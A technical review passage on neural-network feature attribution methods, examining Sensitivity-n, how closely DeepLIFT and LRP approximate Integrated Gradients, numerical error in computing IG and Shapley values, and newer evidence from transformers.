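To test the explanation systematically, Ancona and colleagues defined a property for groups of every size. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set T of n features,

Σ Rᵢ over the features in T = S(x) − S(x with the features in T set to zero)

For n = 1, this is the definition of Occlusion-1. For n = N, the only set contains all the features, and the equation becomes completeness with a zero baseline. IG therefore satisfies Sensitivity-N. So does DeepLIFT, apart from the exceptions for multiplication and max pooling in the previous section, and so does ε-LRP if the network has no biases and its nonlinearities satisfy f(0) = 0.

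In the saturating example, Sensitivity-1 requires both attributions to be 0, but Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1, so no pair of attributions can satisfy both. In general, N attributions would have to satisfy 2ᴺ − 1 equations, one for each non-empty set of features. With ten features, there would be 1,023 equations.

By Proposition 4 in the paper, the methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the inputs of the task. Linearity is sufficient because, when the output is a sum of terms aᵢxᵢ plus a constant, every method gives feature i the attribution aᵢxᵢ, and removing any set of features lowers the output by the sum of their attributions.

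In the printed proof of the other direction, Ancona et al. start from a nonlinear model. They assert that it must have two features for which removing both changes the output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. The two features then interact, so no attributions can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2.

That first step does not hold in general. The function x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear, but removing x₁ lowers the output by x₁² whether or not x₂ is present. Occlusion-1 gives the features x₁² and x₂². IG gives the same, because the average slope along the path for x₁ is

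∫₀¹ 2αx₁ dα = x₁

and multiplying by x₁ gives x₁². Both methods satisfy Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2, and the same is true for every n with more squares in the sum.

Gradient × Input fails Sensitivity-n on this function, since it gives 2x₁² and 2x₂². The function is therefore not a counterexample if the proposition is read as a claim about all the methods at once, but ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is. All five methods in the paper give each feature its own ReLU value and so satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, yet the function is not linear if the features can be positive or negative, as pixels scaled from −1 to 1 can.

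Attributions can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n at a given input exactly when the features don't interact there, meaning that removing any set of them changes the output by the sum of the changes from removing each one separately. Sensitivity-1 then requires the attributions to be those of Occlusion-1. Ancona and colleagues offer the correct intuition that one number per feature leaves too little freedom to describe nonlinear interactions.

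### Twelve networks and a correlation

Real networks have interactions, so the experiments measure how closely each method's attributions correspond to changes in the output. For one input and one value of n, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of n features, with every feature equally likely. For each set, they summed the attributions and measured how much the output changed when they set those features to zero. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the two across the 100 sets, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. They averaged this correlation over about a thousand inputs and repeated the procedure for values of n from one to about 80% of the features, which gives one curve for each method on each network.

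| Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Multilayer perceptron (MLP, fully connected layers only) with two hidden layers of 512 units | 97.9% with ReLU; 98.1% with tanh, sigmoid or softplus |
| MNIST | CNN with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 128 units | 99.1% with ReLU; 98.8% with tanh or softplus; 98.6% with sigmoid |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CNN with four convolutional layers | 80.5% |
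| ImageNet-style photographs | Inception V3, a large CNN that others had already trained | 95.9% on the 1,000 test images |
| IMDB, film reviews rated positive or negative | MLP with one hidden layer of 250 units | 87.3% |
| IMDB | LSTM with 64 units | 87.3% |

Removing a pixel from a photograph meant setting all three of its colour values to zero. Each word in a review was a vector of 32 numbers, and removing the word meant setting all 32 to zero. The reviews were at most 500 words long and used a vocabulary of 5,000. None of the small networks was meant to be state of the art. The simple text network was useful because its behaviour was nearly linear.

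The curves stop short of n = N because there is only one set of N features, and a correlation cannot be computed from a single point. The experiments therefore do not measure completeness itself, although completeness was the starting point for the definition.

### What the curves showed

On the film reviews, all the methods reached nearly the maximum correlation for almost every n with the one-layer MLP. Ancona and colleagues conclude that this network is close to linear, with each word contributing regardless of its context, and that the methods are equivalent on it. The curves support the claim about context, but they cannot establish linearity or equivalence because Pearson correlation ignores scale. For example, if the output is a sum of many squares, Gradient × Input gives attributions exactly twice as large as IG does, yet both methods score 1 for every n.

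The correlation for Occlusion-1 fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, though on simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend Occlusion-1 for finding the few most important features, and IG, DeepLIFT or LRP for measuring the combined effect of many. The first recommendation follows partly from the design of the test, since Occlusion-1 by definition perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single feature. Occlusion-1 is also much slower because it needs one forward pass per feature, or 784 passes for an MNIST digit.

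A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why no method can do best at every size. For a given n, the attributions with the highest possible correlation are, up to a change of scale and an added constant, the average change in output over the sets of size n that contain the feature, minus the average over the sets that do not. For n = 1, these are Occlusion-1's attributions. For larger n, they describe a feature's effect when many others are missing, which may be quite different from its effect when it alone is removed. Summing them for all n from 1 to N − 1, adding the total change in output and dividing by N gives the Shapley value, which is therefore a natural compromise between the sizes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, 2019) later proposed a faster way to approximate it.

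In some cases, such as the MNIST MLP with tanh units, Gradient × Input followed Occlusion-1 more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. Occlusion-1 equals the feature's value times the average slope of the output as that feature alone moves from zero to its value. One pixel out of 784 usually shifts a hidden unit's input only slightly, so the slope at the end of the move, which Gradient × Input uses, is close to the average. IG averages the slopes as all 784 pixels move together, and these slopes may change much more along the way.

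ε-LRP gave the same results as Gradient × Input on the ReLU networks and failed on the sigmoid and softplus networks, for the reasons given in the previous section. Those networks classified digits about as accurately as the others, so the failure is hard to blame on bad training.

Ancona et al. found a "very high correlation" between DeepLIFT and IG, and concluded that DeepLIFT is a good and faster approximation of IG in practice. On the LSTM, however, DeepLIFT diverged from IG and gave no meaningful results. The LSTM is the only one of the twelve networks that multiplies signals together, but the algebra in the previous section makes the exception credible.

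### How closely DeepLIFT matches Integrated Gradients

The claim of "very high correlation" between DeepLIFT and IG rests on the similarity of their curves, which plot the correlation between each method's summed attributions and the change in output. The phrase suggests a correlation between the two methods' attributions, but the paper doesn't compare them feature by feature. Two methods can have the same curve while giving different attributions.

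Correlations behave like the cosines of angles, so two methods that both correlate strongly with the change in output must also correlate fairly strongly with each other. Suppose that on one input, over all sets of n features, both methods have a correlation of r with the change in output. The correlation between their attributions, feature by feature, must then be at least 2r² − 1. This bound is also not in the paper.

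| Score of both methods | Lowest correlation between their attributions that the scores allow |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.98 |

These are worst cases, and the true correlation is probably much higher. But the table shows that matching curves are strong evidence only where both curves are close to 1. Averaging over a thousand inputs weakens the evidence further, because two methods could do well on different inputs and still have the same average. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the two methods' attributions have the same scale.

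Some of the twelve networks are also better tests of this claim than others. The MLP for film reviews has a single hidden layer, so DeepLIFT equals IG exactly on its raw score, as the previous section showed. That agreement is not evidence of how good the approximation is on other networks. Of the ten networks other than this MLP and the LSTM, eight classify MNIST digits, one classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and only the last, Inception V3, resembles the large image classifiers that people wanted to explain in 2018.

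Similar curves are also least informative for large classifiers. In *Restricting the Flow* (2020), Schulz, Sixt and colleagues repeated the procedure on two other ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, using 1,000 images and 100 random sets for each n. When they removed individual pixels, every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, and the scores barely distinguished the methods. They included IG but not DeepLIFT. If the scores on Inception V3 were similarly low, nearly identical curves would be compatible with almost any relation between the two methods.

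It is still plausible that DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients well on small feed-forward networks. Both methods average slopes between the baseline and the input, and Ancona and colleagues began to look for connections between gradient-based methods because the methods' maps looked "surprisingly similar" on several tasks. They write that DeepLIFT is "most often" a good approximation, especially with simple models. Their experiments don't settle whether this holds for large networks.

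The most direct way to measure how far a method's attributions are from those of Integrated Gradients (IG) is to compute both maps for the same inputs and report the difference for each feature. Hesse and colleagues did this for Gradient × Input and found large differences from IG on networks with biases. Their results also apply to ε-LRP if ε is negligible, but not to DeepLIFT, because its ratios of output change to input change differ from the slopes of the activation functions when a network has biases.

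### Signs

Finally, Ancona and colleagues infer that inputs can contain negative evidence, meaning features that lower the output, and that the methods can identify it correctly. They base this on the methods' signed attributions and on correlations that were close to 1 for every method for at least some n.

The correlations do not support this, because all the sets behind one correlation have the same size n. Adding a constant c to every attribution therefore raises every sum by n · c and leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, three features with attributions 3, 1 and −1 have pair sums of 4, 2 and 0. Adding 2 to each attribution gives 5, 3 and 1, with pair sums of 8, 6 and 4. The third feature now seems to raise the output instead of lowering it, but the correlation is the same as before, whatever the network does.

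Schulz and colleagues, for example, proposed a method that adds noise inside the network and estimates, in bits, how much information each region of the image supplies to the prediction. These estimates cannot be negative, so the method cannot show evidence against the prediction. It still had the best Sensitivity-n scores on both networks when the test removed more than about 2,000 pixels.

The experiment on the handwritten zero gives better evidence for negative contributions. When Ancona and colleagues removed the pixels with the lowest attributions first, the output rose. This shows directly that some pixels lowered the score, at least compared with mid-grey.

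Ancona et al. report that on Inception V3 all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly and produced maps full of fine-grained noise. Maps made by occluding patches of the image were smoother. They do not count how many signs were wrong, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) later found the same weakness in DeepSHAP, a close relative of DeepLIFT that averages DeepLIFT attributions over several baselines. In *AttributionLab*, they set the weights of their main network by hand, so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and picks the most common colour. Pixels of the chosen colour raise its score, and pixels of the other colours lower it. DeepSHAP was good at finding the pixels that mattered, but it often gave them the wrong sign, and it gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The test covered a few artificial networks,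 which may not be typical, but the wrong signs were certainly errors of the method because the correct answers were known.

### Grey dots and scattered pixels

All the image networks in the 2018 experiments used the same pixel scale, so removing a random set of pixels covers the picture with mid-grey dots and makes it unlike anything in the training data. On MNIST, where most of each image is background, most removals add grey to an empty area. The test and the methods do use the same baseline. But if that baseline were the background colour, removing a background pixel would change nothing, and IG and DeepLIFT would give it zero attribution. The scores would then depend only on the pen strokes, and the comparison between the methods might change.

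Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters. The background of their images was a very dark grey, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how well its attributions covered the relevant pixels and no others, and counted 0.5 or higher as a pass. IG passed with the true background as its baseline and failed with pure black, as did occlusion, although the two colours look almost identical. A trained network would probably be less sensitive to the difference than this one, whose colour detectors respond only to exact values, so the result shows that the baseline can matter but does not estimate how much it usually does.

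They also checked Sensitivity-n itself. They ranked the attribution methods by their Sensitivity-n scores and by how well they matched the known answer. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, was 0.81. When they altered the network to respond unpredictably to colours it was not built for, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar images, the correlation fell to 0.65. Sensitivity-n was still more reliable than two tests that delete or insert pixels in order of attribution, whose correlations were 0.47 and 0.02 on the altered network.

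Even the 0.81 may overstate how accurate Sensitivity-n's rankings are on networks with many interactions. The class scores of a network that counts pixels are simple sums, so the network has few interactions before the last step, which turns the scores into probabilities. This is close to the ideal case for Sensitivity-n.

Another limitation is that the features are drawn at random. Ancona and colleagues made every feature equally likely to be drawn to avoid assuming which features belong together, which let them use the same test on images and text. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry nearly the same information, so the object usually remains easy to recognise after a twentieth of the pixels are removed at random. A random set will also almost never consist of a whole eye or a whole wheel, so the test is of little use for measuring the effect of removing a meaningful part of the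 picture.

When Schulz and colleagues removed tiles of 8 by 8 pixels instead of single pixels, the scores rose to about 30% of the scale. Occlusion with patches of the same size was then perfect for small n, because its attributions are the changes in output when each tile is removed. Removing single pixels likewise favours Occlusion-1, so the size of the unit removed largely determines which method scores best for small n.

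In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 methods on eight datasets and proposed removing random groups of segments, which are algorithmically detected patches of neighbouring pixels. They argue that the number of possible sets of pixels grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100 random sets become less representative as images get larger.

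The precision of an estimated correlation depends on how many sets one draws, not on how many exist, so this argument is not quite right. With 100 sets and a true correlation near zero, the typical error is about 0.1 for an image of any size. However, the true correlation on large images may itself be below 0.1, so for a single image the error can be larger than the quantity being measured. Segments help because removing them has a larger and more consistent effect, and Gevaert and colleagues found a better signal-to-noise ratio with them on large images. Averaging over a thousand images also shrinks the sampling error to about 0.003, so noise is not a serious objection to the 2018 curves.

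A more serious objection is that the results may not carry over to other data. Gevaert and colleagues found that a method's scores on one dataset did not necessarily predict its scores on another, and that different quality metrics seemed to measure different things. They also found that DeepSHAP did not always do better than plain DeepLIFT, although it has a stronger theoretical basis and needs more computation. They recommend running a new benchmark for each application, which seems wise given how much the results depend on the baseline and the unit of removal.

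Correlating sums of attributions with changes in output remains common. In 2025, *Rethinking Robustness* described it as a popular measure called "fidelity". The measure misses errors in the scale and sign of attributions, but some of these would be easy to detect. Sensitivity-n requires the points to lie on the line through the origin with a slope of 1, whereas a correlation of 1 allows any rising line. Reporting the fitted line's slope and intercept alongside the correlation would reveal attributions that are twice as large as they should be, or that all contain the same added constant.

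## The cost and accuracy of computing Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Measuring how close a fast method comes to Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value requires computing those two as well. For most deep networks, neither can be computed exactly in a reasonable time, so programs approximate both. The amount of computation depends on how accurate the answer needs to be.

### The sum that replaces the integral

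Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral in IG with an average over m evenly spaced points:

Rᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂S(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, summed over k = 1, …, m

When Integrated Gradients is approximated with a single point (m = 1), that point is the input itself, so with a zero baseline the formula reduces to Gradient × Input. Usually, 20 to 300 points are enough to keep the error within 5%, but 100 to 1,000 were used for a network that translates English into German because it is highly nonlinear.

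A function with a single kink, such as ReLU(2x − 1) with baseline 0 and input 1, shows how the error arises. At a point α on the line from baseline to input, the function equals ReLU(2α − 1), so its slope is 0 up to α = ½ and 2 after that. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the exact attribution is 1.

| Points (m) | Slopes at the points | Computed attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 1 |
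| 3 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1.2 |
| 21 | ten of 0, eleven of 2 | 1.05 |

Every even m gives the exact answer only because one point happens to fall on the kink, where software usually sets the slope to 0. For odd m the error is 1/m. The error is larger for a steeper function. ReLU(10x − 9) rises only in the last tenth of the line, and five points give an attribution of 2. Four points at the midpoints of four equal intervals give 0, because they all lie before the kink.

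In general, with m points, a jump of size J in the slope adds at most J/m to the attribution error of a feature that changes by 1. A network whose slopes jump often or sharply along the line therefore needs more points, which fits the experience with the translation network.

### The completeness gap as a check

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, and to raise m if the two disagree. The check adds little computation because it needs only those two outputs.

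Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that this completeness gap equals the error in approximating one integral numerically. If q(α) is again the output along the line, the exact attributions sum to the integral of q′, and the computed ones sum to the average of q′ over the m points. They state the theorem for smooth functions, but the argument also works for ReLU networks unless the line runs along a kink.

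The gap is a single number, though, and there are N attributions that could be wrong. Consider

S = ReLU(2x₁ − 1) − ReLU(2x₂ − 1) + 1.2 · x₃

with all features at 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input. The exact attributions are 1, −1 and 1.2. Three points give 1.33, −1.33 and 1.2. Both sets sum to 1.2, so the gap is zero, yet two of the three values are off by a third and x₁ has wrongly overtaken x₃ as the largest contributor. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, put the point generally: the gap is a lower bound on the total error across features. A large gap proves that the attributions are inaccurate, but a small one doesn't prove that they are accurate.

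A stable ranking of features does not show that the attributions are accurate. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attribute a language model's uncertainty about a multiple-choice answer, measured from 0 to 1, to the words of the question. They use expected gradients, which samples random baselines and random points on the line between each baseline and the input. On four test cases with other prompts as baselines, taking more samples barely changed the ranking of the words, with a median rank correlation of 0.995. But the median completeness gap was 0.065, against their tolerance of 0.01, and the attributions differed by about 16% between sample sizes. With an all-zero baseline, the rank correlation was still 0.98, but the median gap was 0.64, almost two-thirds of the uncertainty scale.

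To get accurate values in one of these cases, they ran IG separately from each of 128 baseline prompts. They used 512 points for each of 123 prompts and 2,048 for each of the other five, so one explanation took 73,216 gradient computations. The average gap fell to 0.004 and the largest to 0.025. They checked each baseline's gap before averaging because errors of opposite sign could cancel out.

The gap cannot detect one failure in the same study. Adding a test result to a medical question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To run IG, Achara and colleagues had to align the version without the result word by word with the version that had it, which changed the baseline's output. The difference to be explained became a rise of 0.003. The attributions summed almost perfectly to 0.003, so they passed the check, but they did not explain the drop of 0.479.

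### How many points are enough

Small networks need few points. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) splits IG attributions into the contributions of individual paths through a network. It examines 16,384 paths from one hidden neuron to the output of a handwritten-digit classifier. With only 8 points, the gap was under 1% of the change in output. On the large majority of images, the 10, 100 and 1,000 strongest paths found with 64 points overlapped by more than 90% with those found with 512 points. These rankings are of internal paths rather than pixels, and the 512-point result is itself an approximation, though probably a very good one.

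The gap was tiny at 8 points even though some contributions were missing, because one neuron adds too little to the total for its absence to be noticeable. With 8 points, every path through the neuron had a computed contribution of exactly zero for 179 images. With 16 points, this happened for only 38. The input to a first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate along the line, so the neuron was probably active near the black baseline and switched off before the first sample point.

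Liu and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies photographs. For pictures of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% of the change in output at 128 points, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. For convertibles, it was still 1.1% at 512 points. They averaged over the 50 images of a class before measuring the gap, so the gaps for single images may well be larger.

### Placing the points better

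Evenly spaced points are wasteful if the gradient is nearly constant over most of the line and changes quickly in one place. Swain and Singhi's RiemannOpt chooses the spacing in advance. It starts from an approximate bound on the error of the sum. If g(α) is the gradient for one feature along the line, then the error is at most about

½ · Σ |g′(αⱼ)| · (αⱼ₊₁ − αⱼ)²

With many points, this bound is smallest when the spacing is inversely proportional to the square root of |g′|, so the points should be twice as close together where the gradient changes four times as fast.

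To estimate |g′|, they computed gradients at 128 evenly spaced points for each of 200 images, took the differences between neighbouring points, and averaged the absolute values over all pixels and images. An optimiser then found the best positions for 16, 32, 64 or 128 points. They reused these positions for all other images, so the preparation takes no more computation than explaining 200 images once. In a ReLU network the gradient changes in jumps and has no useful derivative, but averaging over many pixels and images smooths out the jumps.

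On Inception V3, the gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way from black to the full image, where the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. This is consistent with the earlier finding that scores level off at about a fifth of full brightness. The table shows the average gap as a share of the change in output for ordinary IG and for Blur IG, a variant whose path sharpens a blurred image instead of brightening a black one.

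| Method | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, even spacing | 71% | 37% | 17% | 6.6% |
| IG, RiemannOpt | 40% | 22% | 12% | 6.5% |
| Blur IG, even spacing | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
| Blur IG, RiemannOpt | 27% | 12% | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Swain and Singhi report that choosing the points reduces the number needed by up to a factor of four. This holds for Blur IG, where 16 chosen points do as well as 64 evenly spaced ones. For ordinary IG the reduction is less than twofold, and at 128 points it almost disappears. The first row matters more for anyone using IG on a large image classifier. At 16 or 32 points the attributions miss a large part of the change they are meant to explain, and even 128 points do not reach the 5% target on average. A study that compares a one-pass method with IG at 32 points may therefore be measuring IG's numerical error.

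Exact integration is possible for some networks. In a ReLU network, the gradient along the integration line is constant between the points where it changes abruptly, so a program can find all of those points and add up the integrals of the segments between them. According to Swain and Singhi, ExactLine, an existing algorithm that does this, needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models.

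Feng and colleagues instead change the network so that the integral can be computed exactly, much as removing biases makes a one-pass calculation exact. Their networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, use the activation z + θz² in place of a ReLU. Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial the network computes, so with L blocks the output has degree at most 2ᴸ and its slope along the line has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre integration, which uses unevenly spaced and weighted points, is exact with m points for polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1. Eight points are therefore enough for four blocks, and using eight reduced the gap to the level of rounding error.

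Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a comparable standard network on all five datasets. But the required number of points doubles with every block, and the guarantee doesn't cover ReLUs, attention or output probabilities. In the paper's own tests of explanation quality, ordinary IG scored almost the same as the exact method on the same networks.

### Exact and sampled Shapley values

The compute needed for Integrated Gradients does not depend directly on the number of features, because one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. Each additional feature doubles the number of network runs needed for exact Shapley values. Eighteen features need 262,144 runs, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit would need about 10²³⁶. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, note that computing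 exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method for arbitrary models is very unlikely.

The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. This estimate is unbiased, but its random error shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of orders, so one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), each order gives all the credit to the last feature, so each feature's Shapley value is ½. An estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.05.

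The completeness gap is useless for judging the accuracy of Shapley values estimated from sampled orders. The changes within any single order add up to the whole change in output, so the gap is zero after one order, even though the estimate for the minimum is still (0, 1) or (1, 0). One has to look instead at how much the estimates vary between orders.

### The 2019 algorithm

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross replace random draws with a calculation about averages. The Shapley value of feature i can be written as

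φᵢ = (1/N) · Σ (average effect of adding i to a random set of k other features), summed over k = 0, …, N − 1

For a given k, the weighted sum entering a first-layer unit is roughly normally distributed, because it adds up many randomly chosen terms. Its mean and variance follow from the weights and the input values. The algorithm, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), passes these means and variances through the network layer by layer, using known formulas for how a ReLU or max pooling changes a normal distribution. It does this with and without feature i, and the difference between the two mean outputs is the average effect.

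Using every k takes on the order of N² network evaluations, each requiring about twice the computation of a normal one. For 784 pixels that is still over 600,000 evaluations, so in practice DASP uses only a few evenly spaced values of k. DASP also treats the units in a layer as independent, which they are not, so more computation does not guarantee convergence to the exact values.

They then measured how far several methods were from the Shapley values on three tasks:

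- A network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, sex and 16 measurements of the voice. With 18 features, they could compute exact Shapley values for 100 samples from the test set.
- A convolutional network looked for short patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters. The reference values came from about 800,000 rounds of sampling for each of 50 sequences.
- A convolutional network classified MNIST digits. Here the reference values for 50 images took six million network evaluations and about four hours.

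Ancona et al. computed each method's root-mean-square error and rank correlation against reference Shapley values. DASP was closer to the Shapley values than IG, DeepLIFT and Occlusion-1 on all three tasks, and sampling needed considerably more network evaluations to match it. On the DNA task, the best backpropagation method was DeepLIFT with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer. This makes sense, since RevealCancel's averaging comes from the Shapley value.

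Ancona and colleagues call the backpropagation methods "fast but coarse" approximations of Shapley values. This describes the distances fairly, but IG's distance from the Shapley values is not an error. IG by definition divides the credit for a minimum differently, so adding integration points would not bring it closer. The experiment is useful to someone who has already decided on Shapley values and wants to know whether a faster method can approximate them.

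### Newer estimators

Most recent work on sampling builds on regression. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, runs the network on random sets of features and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. If it used all 2ᴺ sets, the model's coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. Each run helps to estimate every feature's Shapley value, whereas a step through a random order of the features helps to estimate only one. However, KernelSHAP did worse than simple sampling on the MNIST task above.

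Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) improves the choice of sets by making every set size equally likely. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), it is guaranteed to need a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, for a fixed tolerance and probability of failure. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) calls Leverage SHAP the state of the art among regression methods. The paper goes further by fitting a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, computing that model's Shapley values, and using sampling only to correct for the difference between the model and the network. A better fit reduces the random error, and the correction keeps the estimate unbiased.

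The correction matters because, according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), a simple fitted model without it may never converge to the right values, however many runs one makes. *PolySHAP* avoids this by adding feature interactions to the regression in a way that still converges to the exact values. It gives better estimates, but the computation needed for the fit grows with the square of the number of terms, and 784 pixels already have 306,936 pairs. All these methods fix their sampling plan before computing any outputs, whereas *ShapleyOG* (2026) adapts the plan as results come in.

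Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) use no sampling in *ESENSC*. They run the network with each feature alone added to the baseline and with each feature alone removed from the input. They average each feature's two effects, then divide the rest of the total change in output equally among the features that had any effect. This takes 2N + 2 runs for N features.

| Method | Network runs | 18 features | 784 features |
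|---|---|---|---|
| IG with 300 points | 300, with backward passes | 300 | 300 |
| Shapley value, exact | 2ᴺ | 262,144 | about 10²³⁶ |
| Shapley value, 1,000 sampled orders | 1,000 · N | 18,000 | 784,000 |
| DASP, all set sizes | about N², at double cost | 324 | 614,656 |
| ESENSC | 2N + 2 | 38 | 1,570 |

ESENSC equals the Shapley value whenever features interact only in pairs. On a housing dataset, with a neural network and with decision trees, it stayed close to the exact values and did better than KernelSHAP. But Hiraki and colleagues could compute exact values for at most 16 features, and the features added to the original eight were random noise. Their tests with up to 512 features therefore measure only speed.

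When three or more features interact, ESENSC differs from the Shapley value. For x₁ · x₂ · x₃ + x₄, with every feature at 1 and a zero baseline, the Shapley values are ⅓ for each of the first three features and 1 for x₄. ESENSC gives 0.375 to each of the first three and 0.875 to x₄, even though x₄ doesn't interact with any other feature.

Redundant features are a more serious problem. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of four features are present and 0 otherwise. Adding any one feature to the baseline doesn't change the output, and neither does removing any one from the input. ESENSC is therefore undefined, while the Shapley value gives each feature ¼. Pixels in a photograph are often redundant in this way, so ESENSC's good results on tabular data may not carry over to images.

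## Evidence from transformers and other recent models

The algebra that connects DeepLIFT to Integrated Gradients assumes that no unit multiplies two signals. The LSTM was the only network in the 2018 experiments that violated this assumption, and DeepLIFT failed on it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which multiply signals in every layer, so the agreement between the two methods in the 2018 experiments may not hold for these models.

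A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Attention gives each token a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, with weights computed from products of vectors. Gated layers multiply two transformed copies of the same vector. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size, so every output depends on every input.

### LRP rules for products

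Gradient × Input attributes the full value of a product to each factor. For a · b with a = 3 and b = 2, each factor gets 6, so the attributions sum to 12 although the output is 6. LRP's half rule halves the gradient at the product, so each factor gets 3 and the attributions sum to the output. IG and the Shapley value, with a zero baseline, also assign 3 to each factor.

This match with IG can disappear when other operations surround the product. The earlier example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) outputs 1 at (2, 1), and IG attributes 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂. The half rule gives each factor ½. The second factor passes its ½ to x₂. The first factor's ReLU has input 2 − 1 = 1, so the ε rule passes ½ · 2/1 = 1 to x₁ and −½ to the bias. LRP with the half rule therefore attributes (1, ½) to the inputs, which differs from IG, though it conserves relevance when the bias's share is included.

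Normalization causes a different problem. For example, x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) equals 0.6 at (3, 4), where Gradient × Input gives 0.384 to x₁ and −0.384 to x₂. The two attributions cancel at every input, because their sum measures how the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, and here it does not change. The LRP rule treats the divisor, here 5, as a constant, so it gives x₁ the full 0.6 and x₂ nothing. This prevents the relevance from vanishing, but it does not show that x₂ lowers the output.

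The rule for attention likewise treats the attention weights as constants. It passes relevance to the vectors that attention averages, but not through the computation of the weights. A token that affects the output only by changing the attention weights therefore receives zero relevance. This violates Sensitivity(a) when that token is the only difference between the input and the baseline.

For activation functions, the rule uses the ratio f(z)/z from the analysis of ε-LRP, where z is the input to the activation function f. Transformers often use GELU, which is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU passes through the origin, so its ratio stays bounded near z = 0, unlike the sigmoid's. The ratio can still differ in sign from the slope. At z = −1, for example, the slope is −0.08 and the ratio is 0.16.

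*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects these rules and applies most of them to language models. It takes the rules for attention and normalization from *XAI for Transformers*.

| Operation | LRP rule | Use in the RelP experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Treat the divisor as a constant | All models |
| Activation function | Use f(z)/z in place of the slope | All models |
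| Weighted sum | Ordinary gradient | All models |
| Gate | Half the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma2, the only models with gates |
| Attention | Treat the weights as constants | None |

### Attributions for words and genes

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides useful evidence on the 2018 finding, though a feature-by-feature comparison of DeepLIFT and IG on a transformer would be a more direct test. Guo, Ding and colleagues train a network to produce explanations. To evaluate it, they score existing methods on ten measures, most of which remove words and track the model's prediction. Their text models include an LSTM and a transformer that classify film reviews from IMDB, the source of the reviews in the 2018 experiments. IG and DeepLIFT both use a zero baseline, and IG uses 20 points.

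| Measure, on film reviews | LSTM: IG | LSTM: DeepLIFT | Transformer: IG | Transformer: DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the effect of removing 10 random words (higher is better) | 0.201 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Average prediction while removing words, highest attribution first (lower is better) | 0.167 | 0.442 | 0.307 | 0.599 |
| Average prediction while adding words, highest attribution first (higher is better) | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.766 | 0.800 |
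| Average rank among nine methods, over all ten measures | 3.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

The first of the ten measures is the Sensitivity-n correlation for n = 10. IG beats DeepLIFT on seven of them on both the LSTM and the transformer, so the two methods' attributions differ on both networks. The LSTM result agrees with the one from 2018. The transformer result is new, but it doesn't identify which operation causes the difference, since attention, normalization and ordinary nonlinearities could all contribute.

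IG is not the best method on the transformer either. Occluding single words gives an average rank of 3.6 and a correlation of 0.119 on the first measure, about twice IG's correlation. DeepLIFT is still much faster than IG, taking 0.54 milliseconds per review instead of 21.9.

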